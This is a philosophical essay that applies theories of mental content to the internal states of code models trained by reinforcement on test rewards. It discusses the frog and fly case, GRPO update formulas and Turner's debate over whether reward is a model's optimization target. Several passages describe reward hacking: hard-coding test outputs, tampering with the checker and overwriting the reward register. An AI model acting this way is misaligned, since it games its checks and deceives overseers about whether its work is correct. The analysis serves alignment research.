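# What a code model's internal states represent when passing tests is what earns reward

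## Background: representation, error and the frog that snaps at flies

A code model is a neural network that writes computer programs, usually in response to a request in ordinary language. Developers train many such models partly by trial and error. The model writes a program, tests produce a score for it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, the model has internal states that help it write programs that pass. If those states represent anything, they might represent that the score will be high, that the tests pass, that the program is correct, or that the user has what they wanted. In most training runs, these conditions occur together most of the time.

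A *test suite* is a finite set of inputs with required outputs or behaviours. The *checker* is the software that runs a program against the suite and reports success or failure. The *reward* is the number that the training algorithm is designed to increase. It is stored in the *reward register*. In the simplest arrangement, the checker's report sets it to 1 for success and 0 for failure. This kind of training is called *reinforcement learning*. A learner acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm strengthens the tendencies that led to them.

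Suppose a user asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and by an oversight all three tests use lists of odd length. The model writes a program that sorts the list and returns the middle item. The median of an even-length list is the average of the two middle items, so for the list 1, 2, 3, 10 the program returns 3 when it should return 2.5. It still passes the tests. Just before submitting, the model was in an internal state, S, that training had strengthened because the programs it submits in that state tend to pass. S was accurate if it represented that the tests would pass, but in error if it represented that the program was correct. The program, the tests and the reward are not enough to determine which of these S represented.

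Philosophers have argued over the same difficulty since the 1980s, mostly using a frog as the example. They were writing about animals and people, so applying any of their arguments to S extends it beyond the cases its author had in mind.

### Content and misrepresentation

The *content* of a state is what the state represents, and it fixes when the state is true, accurate or satisfied. A state *misrepresents* when it is false, inaccurate or unsatisfied given its content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out, the truth of a belief that today is sunny depends both on the weather and on the belief's being about sunshine. Had it been a belief that today is hot, the same weather might have made it false. So we have to say what S represents before we can use the bug in the median program to show that S is mistaken.

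Desires and motor commands have content, just as beliefs do. A desire can go unsatisfied, and a limb can fail to carry out a motor command. S might be more like a verdict (this will pass) or more like a goal (get this to pass), and in either case we can ask what it represents.

In a 1988 passage that appears in Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, Fred Dretske argued that only a system with the power to get things wrong has, in its power to get things right, "something approximating meaning". Smoke, for example, reliably goes with fire, so it is evidence of fire for anyone who knows the connection. But smoke from a smoke machine isn't false, because smoke has no content of its own to get wrong. A theory of content that makes error impossible therefore fails.

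The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of what makes a state a representation at all from the question of what gives it its particular content. The frog example, like most of the literature, concerns the second question. Neither question has an obvious answer for a code model's state S, since S might turn out to be only a link in a mechanism and represent nothing.

Most of the theories in this debate also try to explain content in terms that do not presuppose it, such as causes, correlations and histories. Saying that S means "the program is correct" because the engineers think of it that way explains the content of S by appealing to the content of the engineers' thoughts. That may be acceptable for an artefact, but it does not explain how the engineers' own thoughts got their content.

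### From causes to functions

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it. On the *crude causal theory*, a representation R has the content "an F is present" if and only if every R is caused by the presence of an F. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed in 1987 that this theory leaves no room for error. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the case, Joan has a type of belief that cats usually cause, and one day a small fox causes it. Intuitively, Joan wrongly believes there is a cat. But on the crude theory the content cannot be "a cat is present", because not every belief of that type has a cat as its cause. It has to be something like "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. Any other cause, such as a raccoon, would broaden the content in the same way.

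S would have the same problem. Once the faulty median program has activated S, its content widens to something like "the program is correct, or wrong only about lists of even length".

One repair is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions. Joan's belief would then mean "cat" because only cats cause it in daylight at close range, and having it in response to a fox at dusk would be an error. But it is hard to say which conditions are good without covertly relying on the belief's content, since "good" here presumably means good for telling cats from foxes. Dretske's 1981 book offered a variant. As Roche and Sober describe it in *Disjunction and Distality*, only the causes at work during a training period count, and errors become possible once the period ends. Code models literally have a training period, but the variant would not make "the program is correct" the content of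 S, because wrong programs that passed the tests already activated S during training.

Dretske's later proposal, which much of the field took up in some form, begins with *indication*. A state indicates a condition when the condition holds and was certain to hold, given the state and suitable background circumstances. This means that nothing can indicate a cat when there is no cat. To allow for error, Dretske suggested in 1986 that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A heart can have the function of pumping blood even if it fails to pump, and a state can likewise have the function of indicating cats even if it sometimes occurs when there are none.

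The account then depends on what a function is. The usual answer in this literature is the *etiological* one, on which functions come from history. On Karen Neander's 1991 definition for physiology, roughly, an item's function is to do what earlier items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind it. On Larry Wright's older formula, which Martínez borrows in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, if the function of X is Z, then at least "X is there because it does Z". Hearts make a thumping noise, but no ancestor left more offspring because of it, so thumping is not a function of the heart.

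Defining function by history allows an item to have a function it cannot perform. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it. A definition based on what the gland is now disposed to do would rule this out, and with it the possibility of error. The rival systemic theory defines a part's function as its contribution to some complex activity of the whole, and critics object that it too gives no adequate account of malfunction.

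Some versions of the theory count only recent selection, because a trait can lose the function it was first selected for. The forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors spread because they enabled flight, but flight is not the function of a penguin's flippers. Some philosophers also count processes other than natural selection over many generations. Dretske appealed to conditioning within one animal's life, and David Papineau to learning more broadly. Justin Garson has argued that it is enough for a process to retain some items and discard others, even if nothing reproduces. Reinforcement learning is relevant here only because of these wider notions of selection.

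*Teleosemantic* theories hold that content depends on functions of this kind. They describe what a state is "supposed" to do, which can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that such norms are descriptive: they let us say that a state has malfunctioned, but they don't imply anything about what anyone ought to do. If S had the function of indicating a high reward, that would be a fact about its past, and it would not make high reward worth having.

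### The frog

Functions make room for error. Whether they also settle which occurrences are the errors is a further matter, and here the frog comes in.

Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts first described the fly-catching mechanism of the frog *Rana pipiens*. When a small dark object moves across the frog's visual field, a certain state arises in its visual system and the frog shoots out its tongue. In the wild such objects are often flies, so the frog often gets a meal, but it will also snap at a BB pellet. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, lists the contents that philosophers have found plausible for the state: there is a small, dark, moving thing at a certain location; there is a fly there; there is frog food there. Nobody wants to say that the state represents pellets, but whether the frog has made a mistake depends on which of these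 contents the state has.

| What the frog snaps at | "Small, dark, moving thing" | "Fly" | "Frog food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| A small dark beetle that is good to eat | accurate | inaccurate | accurate |
| A BB pellet | accurate | inaccurate | inaccurate |
| An experimenter's hand | inaccurate | inaccurate | inaccurate |

Frogs with damage to the thalamus do try to catch hands, as in the last row, and even their own limbs. This behaviour shows that a frog can be wrong even if the content is "small, dark, moving thing". On that reading, a brain-damaged frog that snaps at a hand is wrong, although a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is not. Some early discussions wrongly assumed that the content had to be "fly" or "frog food" for the frog ever to be wrong.

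The frog's history rules out some of these contents. A stray pellet may reliably cause the state, but catching pellets did not help the mechanism survive, so the mechanism did not acquire the function of indicating pellets. But each of the three serious candidates helps explain why the mechanism survived. Ancestral frogs got food by catching flies, and they caught flies by responding to small dark moving things. In Neander's phrase, which Bergman adopts, an "in order to" relation orders the candidates: the frog tracks small dark things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. She calls the candidates near the perceptible surface "low" and those near the benefit "high".

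Martínez shows that adding up gains and losses in fitness, however carefully, would not settle whether the frog's mechanism detects flies or small dark moving things. His example is an imaginary creature that grabs orange, round things, most of which are peaches, but the same arithmetic applies to the frog. Suppose that ancestral frogs met 100 small dark moving things, of which 90 were flies and 10 were specks of mud. They snapped at all of them, gaining 10 units of fitness from each fly and losing 1 unit on each speck. If the mechanism is scored as a fly detector, it had 90 hits, which gained 900 units, and 10 false alarms, which lost 10, for a net gain of 890. If it is scored as a detector of small dark moving things, it had 100 hits and no false alarms, and the hits gained 8.9 units each on average, which again makes 890. The second description counts the specks of mud as hits instead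 of false alarms, but the totals have to agree because both descriptions cover the same episodes.

The two readings differ in how they trade reliability against value. On the low reading, the state was accurate 100 times out of 100 and an accurate state was worth 8.9, while on the high reading it was accurate 90 times and an accurate state was worth 10. One can prefer contents that make a state reliable or contents that make it valuable when accurate, but the frog's history gives no basis for choosing between them.

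### Four problems that the frog runs together

Writers often use "the indeterminacy problem" as a single name for at least four problems, and a solution to one may not help with the others.

Joan's fox raises the *disjunction problem*, which is to explain why a state means "A" and not "A or B" when both A and B can cause it. Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a thought that means "dog" although dogs and blows to the head both cause it. Fodor insisted that some symbols have disjunctive contents and are accurate in both cases, while others have a simple content and are sometimes false. A theory has to allow for both kinds of symbol, so it cannot solve the problem by ruling out disjunctive contents altogether.

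The *distality problem* is the question of why a state represents a remote item in a causal chain and not a nearer one. A person who sees a chair across the room represents the chair, which is several causal steps away, and not the light coming off it or the firing of cells in the retina. That is why the person can walk over and sit down. Dretske gives a simpler example. Certain ocean bacteria cannot live with much oxygen, and they contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the Northern Hemisphere the field lines slope downward toward the north, so a north-seeking bacterium swims down into the oxygen-poor sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet above it, it will swim up into water with too much oxygen and die.

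Whether the bacterium's inner compass is in error depends on its function. It is in error if its function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, because the bar magnet sets that field and the compass followed it perfectly. Both descriptions fit the history, since selection could favour tracking oxygen-free water only by favouring tracking the field. Adding a light sensor that also guides the bacterium down into the dark does not settle the question. The state could still have the function of indicating "magnetic north this way or less light this way", which is disjunctive and still concerns the bacterium's immediate surroundings rather than oxygen-free water.

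Roche and Sober distinguish the disjunction problem from the distality problem, though the last point might suggest that they are the same. In the disjunction problem, "cat" and "cat or fox" are about the same moment and are linked logically, since if there is a cat, then there is a cat or a fox. In the distality problem, a cat causes a pattern on the retina, and the two are different events at different moments.

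Solving one of the two problems can also make the other harder to solve. On one of the eight basic theories that Roche and Sober examine, a state's content is whichever candidate makes the state most probable. Suppose that Joan's state arises in 90% of her encounters with cats and 10% of her encounters with small foxes, and that she meets the two equally often. Then "cat" makes the state 90% probable and "cat or fox" makes it only 50% probable, so the content is "cat" and Joan is in error when a fox causes the state. But suppose also that cats and foxes affect the state only through a certain retinal pattern, that the pattern always produces the state, and that cats produce the pattern nine times in ten. The pattern makes the state certain, while "cat" makes it only 90% probable, so on this theory Joan's belief is about her own retina. More generally, if a cause works entirely through a nearer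 link that raises the probability of the state, the cause cannot make the state more probable than that link does.

Roche and Sober examined the eight theories and 240 hybrids of them, all of which fix content by probabilities and causal relations alone. Some handle the disjunction problem and some handle the distality problem, but none handles both. If that result carries over to code models, measuring how closely S correlates with passing tests and with correct programs will not be enough to settle what S represents, however good the measurements are.

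Fodor uses the frog to raise the *problem of co-occurring properties*. He assumes, unrealistically but for the sake of argument, that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things and vice versa. If snapping at flies was adaptive, then snapping at small, dark, moving things was equally adaptive, on the same occasions. One can describe the function either way, but if the content depends on which description someone chooses, it is not a natural fact about the frog. Unlike the bacterium's case, this one involves no chain of events, because the fly and the small, dark thing are one object with two properties.

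Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, notes that some of Fodor's formulations make the stronger demand that teleosemantics exclude contents such as "fly or pellet" even where there were no pellets in the relevant past. Artiga replies that one could equally demand the exclusion of "fly or flying pig". Everyone faces the puzzle of telling natural properties from gerrymandered ones, so it would be unfair to hold it against theories of content in particular. The reply seems right, but it covers only invented disjunctions. It doesn't apply to the choice between being a fly and being small and dark, since both are ordinary properties.

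The fourth is the *problem of complex causal roles*, which can arise even when the properties do not coincide. Neander (1995) gives the example of a population of antelopes in which an altered form of haemoglobin spreads. The new form increases oxygen uptake, which lets the antelopes move to higher ground with richer summer pasture. They therefore eat better, resist disease, outrun predators, attract mates and leave more young. On the etiological theory, a trait's function is whatever earlier instances did that was adaptive and led to selection, so all of these effects count as functions of the altered haemoglobin. The frog's mechanism has a similar history. It responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch and eat them, and so survive and breed. Even in a pond full of inedible specks, where things are often small and dark without being nutritious, both properties help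 explain why the mechanism spread.

Artiga uses a coarser division. *Horizontal* indeterminacy concerns which state of affairs along the causal path to a representation is the one represented. *Vertical* indeterminacy concerns which property of a single state of affairs is represented. His example is the dragonfly, which catches its prey about 95% of the time using neurons that stay silent until a target of the right apparent size moves in the right direction. The horizontal question is whether these neurons represent a mosquito or a pattern of light on the eye. The vertical question is whether they represent the mosquito as a mosquito, as something black or as something nutritious. The division is useful for insects, but it classes both Fodor's coinciding properties and much of Neander's complex causal story as vertical. Better evidence about the environment could separate the coinciding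 properties, but it would not resolve the indeterminacy Neander describes.

A theory can remove this indeterminacy and still assign wildly implausible contents, which philosophers call an *adequacy problem*. As Neander once remarked, one could rule that every mental state represents that today is Tuesday. Ruling that the frog represents all the candidates at once, as a small, dark, moving, nutritious, fitness-enhancing fly, arguably has a milder form of the same problem. For animals, common sense and the sciences of perception limit which contents are plausible, though Martínez concedes that these limits are rough. There is much less to go on for S, because hardly anyone has settled intuitions about what a network's activity should mean.

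The median program involves all four problems. S arises for correct programs, and it may also arise for programs that merely *hard-code* the expected outputs, returning stored answers to the test inputs without computing anything. That makes "correct or hard-coded" a rival to "correct", and so raises the disjunction problem. There is a causal chain as well. A program's correctness helps to make the tests pass, the passing tests make the checker report success, and the report sets the register. Content near the register end of this chain is *proximal* and content near the correctness of the program, or the user's intent, is *distal*. (The fit with the bacterium is imperfect. The magnetic field acts on the magnetosome before the bacterium turns, whereas S arises before any test has run, so S is more like a forecast than a perception. "Proximal" here means near the reward, not near S.)

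If the test suites used in training happened to catch every fault, code would pass exactly when it was correct, and the model would be in the position of Fodor's frog. The history that strengthened S also has the same structure as the antelopes' history. S helped the model return the right item, which made the tests pass. The passing tests produced the report, the report set the register, and this led the algorithm to strengthen S.

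An engineer who notices the oversight can add a fourth test with a list of even length. That would separate passing from correctness for this program, and enough tests of that kind would largely remove the co-occurrence. A checker that rejected hard-coded answers would narrow the disjunction. Neither change affects the chain, because a better suite still influences the model only through a checker's report and a number in a register.

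## How test rewards change a model, and which of its states could have content

Training on test rewards repeats one cycle thousands of times. The model gets a prompt, such as a request for a function, and writes several programs. The programs differ because, at each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The checker then records a 1 for each program that passes the tests and a 0 for each that fails. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, then adjusts the model to make programs with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

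DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero in roughly this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, on mathematics and other subjects as well as code. For competition programming, a compiler ran the answers against predefined test cases. The paper calls the result "objective feedback on correctness". Engineers often describe test results this way, although the results directly show only how a program does on those test cases.

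### The update formula

In a simple form, the adjustment is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-\mu)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1,\dots,y_G$ are the $G$ programs that the model wrote for it.
- $R_i$ is the reward for program $y_i$: 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed.
- $\mu$ is the average of the $G$ rewards. In a group with both passes and failures, $R_i-\mu$ is positive for the passes and negative for the failures.
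- $\theta$ stands for the model's *weights*, the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the network responds to any input. $\theta_{\text{new}}$ stands for the weights after the step.
- $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes $y_i$ in answer to $x$.
- $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is a gradient. It contains one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which the logarithm of that probability would rise if the weight increased. Moving the weights along the gradient makes $y_i$ more likely, and moving them against it makes $y_i$ less likely.
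- $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

This version is called Dr. GRPO. The better-known GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used, also divides $R_i-\mu$ by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this division can make training unstable on very easy or very hard prompts, where the standard deviation is small. DeepSeek's objective also has terms that limit how much the model can change.

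The reward enters the formula only as a multiplier on the gradient of the program's probability. The algorithm never computes how the checker's mark would change if the program changed. Two checkers that gave the same marks to the same programs would therefore produce the same update, even if one proved each program correct and the other ran only three tests.

The update is also a comparison. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if $k$ of the $G$ programs pass, everything in the formula after $\alpha$ equals

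$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar{s}_+-\bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average gradient of the passing programs and $\bar{s}_-$ that of the failing ones. Whatever the two averages share drops out. If every program passes, or every program fails, the whole expression is zero and the model does not change. This happens a lot. For a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight answers would be unanimous.

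The update makes a passing program more likely by changing weights all along the path from prompt to program. These include the weights that produce S, the internal state that precedes submission, and the weights through which S affects what the model does next. S itself lasts only while the network is processing a particular text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish such temporary *activations* from the weights, which persist. So training retains a disposition to enter S in some circumstances and to act on it in certain ways. Likewise, evolution preserved the frog's wiring, while the frog's internal state occurs only when flies are present.

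Every token in a program gets the same multiplier, even a misleading comment in a program that happens to pass. A single update will therefore strengthen many useless features. Over many groups, though, features that don't affect passing appear about equally often in passing and failing programs, so the updates to them tend to cancel.

### Whether reinforcement is selection

According to teleosemantics, S has content only if it or the mechanism behind it has a function. Functions usually come from natural selection or, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "some other similar process". It is debatable whether the update formula describes a similar enough process.

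The case in favour starts from learning in animals. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, describes an animal that can run, jump or pull a lever. Pulling the lever brings a food pellet, so the animal comes to pull it more often. Garson argues that lever-pulling thereby acquires a function, possibly one with no precedent in evolution. His reason is that this history does everything philosophers want from an account of function. It separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why an item is there, and allows the item to have a function it cannot perform.

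The internal state S now leads the model to submit its program because programs submitted in that state tended to pass. Training compares programs that pass with programs that fail, and it reinforces S because S is more common before those that pass. Suppose that most of the model's programs, good and bad, also open with a comment. Training would not reinforce the comments in this way, because they make no difference to passing. S can still occur before a program that fails.

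Garson's remark about an animal pulling a lever needs care when applied to code models. He says that one correct explanation of why the animal pulls the lever is that pulling it results in a reward, which is another way of saying that the behaviour has the function of producing the reward. The animal's reward is a food pellet, but in the code model's case "reward" is the name of a number in a register. Applying the remark unchanged would place S's function at the register end of the causal chain merely because engineers called that number "reward".

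One objection to calling this selection is that mutations arise at random with respect to an organism's needs, while the gradient gives a direction in which to move every weight. Goldstein and Levinstein accept the difference but think it irrelevant to teleosemantics, because in both cases an optimization process "creates a clear sense of a goal" and of normal and abnormal pursuit of it. Optimization doesn't always single out one goal, since the frog's evolution was also an optimization process and left several goals equally clear. But they seem right that the direction given by the gradient doesn't matter. The etiological definition concerns why an item persists, so a trait that arose from a directed mutation and then spread because of its effects would still satisfy it. The difference is also smaller with test rewards than in the training on text that they mostly discuss, because the model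 draws its programs at random and the test results affect the weights only afterwards.

The objection that nothing in the model reproduces is harder to answer. *Learning and Selection Processes* (2010) states the etiological definition in terms of an item's ancestors, and it isn't obvious that a pattern of activation has any. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, holds that when an animal learns by trial and error, each performance of a rewarded behaviour is a copy of earlier ones. One could say the same of successive occurrences of S, although "copy" is a loose word for something the model computes afresh from its weights each time.

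Garson would drop the requirement that selected items reproduce. The developing brain keeps some synapses and loses others, depending on what they do, and synapses do not reproduce. He sees no good reason to say that trial and error creates functions but this process does not. In his view, an item has a function if its effects made it persist better than its rivals in a population. *Teleological Explanations and Selective Mechanisms* also proposes a minimal account of selection, based on "differential reinforcement".

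Garson's definition still calls for a population, and here there is only one network. The best candidate is the population of responses that the network might give. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) points out that a list of probabilities can describe either one learner's tendencies or the shares of different types in a population, since drawing an action from the learner is equivalent to drawing an individual from the population. The shares also change in similar ways. Evolutionary game theorists model selection with the *replicator equation*,

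$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar{R})$$

where $w_i$ is the share of type $i$, $r_i$ is its payoff and $\bar{R}$ is the average payoff across the population. Types that do better than average spread, and the factor $R_i-\mu$ in the update formula plays the part of $r_i-\bar{R}$. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which cites a 1997 theorem by Börgers and Sarin, some standard learning rules turn into this equation as their steps shrink towards zero.

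Ordinary gradient training does not exactly follow the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) considers a mixture of policies whose shares depend on adjustable scores. Under gradient ascent, the score of policy $i$ changes at the rate $w_i(r_i-\bar{R})$. The replicator equation has the same form, but it gives the change in the policy's share, not its score. Recovering that equation requires the *natural* gradient, which accounts for how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) bases a training rule for neural networks on this connection. Real networks depart further from the equation because their responses share weights, so making one program more likely also changes the probability of programs the model has never written.

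Still, training on tests makes behaviours more or less frequent depending on their effects, so anyone who accepts that animal learning can ground functions has little reason to deny that this training can too. A theorist who insists on natural selection can reject both, and on that view S gets no content from training. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that it will be hard to account for what language models can do with such a strict theory, and point to the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that learning from feedback can supply the relevant functions. One could also trace a language model's purposes through the gradient-descent algorithm to the people who designed it, and from them to evolution. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes that chain but doesn't treat it as a necessary part of the theory.

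### Verdicts, goals and critics

So far S has stood for whatever state precedes submission. There may be no single such state, and if there is one, correlations alone would not locate it. Landau and Keren argue that strong claims about what a model represents require finding the states that carry the content and working out how the rest of the system uses them. They cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more accidental correlations between their activations and any property of interest.

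If researchers did find such a state, it might be *descriptive*, a verdict such as "this program will pass". In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) sets out conditions from Fred Dretske that such a state could meet: the state correlates with some feature of the environment, the system learns to produce a certain output when in that state, and it learns to do so partly because of the correlation. In Butlin's example, a bird learns to peck at red pellets. A code model could likewise learn to submit programs when in a certain state because that state correlates with some feature of the program. Dretske's conditions do not determine which feature, because in training the state correlated with both passing the tests and being correct.

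Such a verdict might still fall short of a belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. They think the states of a model trained only to predict text may well not meet this condition, because a false representation that helped with prediction would still serve its purpose. Further training can change this if it rewards truthfulness. Test rewards do not reward truthfulness directly, since a program that passes earns 1 whatever verdict the model had reached about it. An accurate verdict can increase the reward only if the model uses it, for example by reworking a program because S has not appeared.

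S might instead be *directive*, a goal such as "get this to pass". Butlin argues that reinforcement learning can give a system goals, while training on labelled examples does not, because only reinforcement learning makes a system produce outputs for what they contribute to later success. His example is a network that learned to play Atari games, where each move changes what appears on the screen. The argument does not extend straightforwardly to a model that writes one program and stops, although each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next.

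A third possibility is that a state both describes and directs. The frog's state seems to mean "snap there" as much as "food there", and the frog need not have separate states for the two. Millikan calls such states *pushmi-pullyu representations*. S could combine "this program will pass" with "submit it". The dispute between proximal and distal contents would then concern only the descriptive half.

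Content might also belong to a different network. PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm, uses a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward to expect from a given point onwards. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that GRPO saves computation by replacing the critic with a baseline calculated from the group. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the group's average as an estimate of the same quantity. If three programs out of five pass, the estimate is 0.6. Under GRPO, this estimate is a number in the training software and not a state of any network.

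Where there is a critic, its history differs from that of S. The algorithm strengthens S for leading to reward, whereas it moves the critic's estimates towards the rewards that actually arrive. The critic therefore improves by being accurate, including about programs that fail. The Atari system that Butlin describes learned estimates in a similar way. It adjusted $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the value of action $a$ in situation $s$, according to the error

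$$R+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the next situation. A code model's critic has a better claim than S to represent the number in the register, because the algorithm corrects it by comparison with that number. Even so, the number goes with the test results, so the comparison does not exclude every rival content. Developers also have no need of the critic once training is over, and its content would not tell us what the finished model represents.

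In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan gives learning signals a larger role. Tan holds that to desire something is to be disposed to produce a learning signal when one represents it as having happened, and that systems with a critic can have desires. Tan does not discuss code models, but on this theory the desire seems to belong to the model together with its training apparatus. If so, a model whose weights no longer change would have no such desire.

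The table shows how each candidate content reads for a verdict, for a goal and for a critic's estimate.

| Content | A verdict is true if | A goal is satisfied if | An estimate of 0.9 is accurate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | the register will hold 1 | the register comes to hold 1 | 90% of similar cases end with a stored 1 |
| Checker | the checker will report success | the checker comes to report success | 90% end with a report of success |
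| Tests | the program will pass these tests | the model produces a program that passes them | 90% of similar programs pass |
| Correctness | the program is correct | the model produces a correct program | 90% are correct |
| Intent | the program does what the user wanted | the user gets what they wanted | 90% do what the user wanted |

The content we assign to a verdict affects only when the model is mistaken, but the content we assign to a goal also affects which actions would achieve it. The model could achieve a goal about the register by overwriting the stored number, a goal about the checker's report by tampering with the checker, or a goal about the tests by hard-coding the expected outputs, all without producing a correct program.

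### The reward is not an input

Something in front of the frog helps cause the frog's state, and whichever of the rival contents the state has, the thing it represents is usually already there. But S arises in the code model before any test has run, when the model's only inputs are the prompt and the program. The reward comes later and goes to the training algorithm, which changes the weights, and the model never receives it as an input.

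The difference between the frog and the code model is easy to overstate, since the frog's meal also comes after the snap and reproductive success is not an input to any frog's visual system. But with the frog, the candidates near the perceptible surface act on the eye, and the benefit comes later. With the code model, the distal conditions are already in place when S arises, because the program is already correct or incorrect and the user already wants something. The proximal ones, the checker's report and the stored number, come later, so they can be effects of that occurrence of S but not causes of it. Earlier reports and numbers did help to shape the weights.

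*Coding agents*, models that can run commands as well as write text, are partly an exception. They often run tests before submitting and read the results as text, so S could be a response to a report that the tests passed. The agent still does not read the reward register, and the tests it can see may not be the ones that determine its reward.

Some experimental systems receive past rewards as inputs. For example, a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can be trained to choose repeatedly between two options whose payoffs sometimes swap. If its inputs include earlier rewards, it can learn to switch options after a run of zeros, and once trained it can do this without any further change to its weights. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a system that tracks reward, but ordinary training on tests doesn't provide the input that would make this easy.

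### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues against assuming that a system trained on reward will aim at reward. Turner argues that reward strengthens the thinking that led to it, whatever that thinking was about. Suppose someone goes out for pizza because the shop is nearby and it will be fun to see friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts about the shop and the friends. It would strengthen the thought "this will activate my reward circuitry" only if that thought had also helped lead to the decision. Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something the system must want.

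The update formula partly supports Turner. It multiplies the gradient of what the model did by a number, and has no term that favours thoughts about that number. In an added note, Turner limits the essay to algorithms like this one, which adjust a model's behaviour directly. He also withdrew his original statement that reward reinforces the computations that precede it, because this is not true in general. He now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

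Turner argues that training can select for models that get a lot of reward without producing models that seek it, because it selects just as strongly for anything that correlates with reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

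This is Fodor's problem of co-occurring properties again. Turner correctly uses it to show that a model selected for getting reward doesn't necessarily aim at reward. By the same reasoning, a model selected for writing correct programs doesn't necessarily aim at correctness.

Turner's claim is also narrower than a claim about content. He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward. A model could also have a verdict about the register and not be a reward optimizer, if it did not act to bring the reward about. The argument is therefore mainly about goals and has little bearing on verdicts and critics.

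In the comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that once a model understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should eventually favour it. Steve Byrnes replied that training may never get that far. If reward and task completion go together early on, an agent may come to care about completion and later avoid experiences that would change this. Christiano thought this would require reward to match task completion perfectly in practice, "an extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden argued similarly that when people rate a model's work, it can almost always earn slightly more reward by reasoning about what the rater will like than by reasoning about the task. Byrnes agreed that this was a real pressure but said other features of the algorithm could outweigh it. He would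 have claimed only that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

Christiano's condition fails for incomplete test suites, since some wrong programs pass. But this favours a goal of passing the tests as much as a goal about the register. To favour the register, training would have to include cases where the stored number differed from the test results, or aiming at reward would need some other advantage. Generality might be one. *Physics of RL* offers a toy model in which training on diverse tasks favours patterns of thought that work across all of them. Unlike "pass the unit tests", "do what gets rewarded" applies to mathematics and essays as well as code.

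Richard Ngo accepted Turner's main point but said he had stated it much too strongly. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* calls Turner's claims true and important but narrows them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the causal chain past the register by discussing models that might aim to be selected for deployment, even if that means less reward. It puts hard-coding answers in a separate category because that motive lies further back in the chain.

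By 2025, language models were hard-coding test answers often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He answered on his website that "reward hacking" covers two things. In *reward optimization*, a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. In *specification gaming*, it finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as hard-coding. He said that he had argued only against expecting reward optimization, and that people were seeing almost entirely specification gaming.

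Turner still holds that reward is not a system's target merely by definition, that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, and that systems trained by reinforcement will not primarily optimize reward. But he gave up one argument for this last claim. In 2022 he argued that a system would lack information about reward early in training, so thoughts about reward would come too late to become its main motive. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement begins, so reinforcement could strengthen such thoughts from the start. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, partly for this reason and partly because models may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward.

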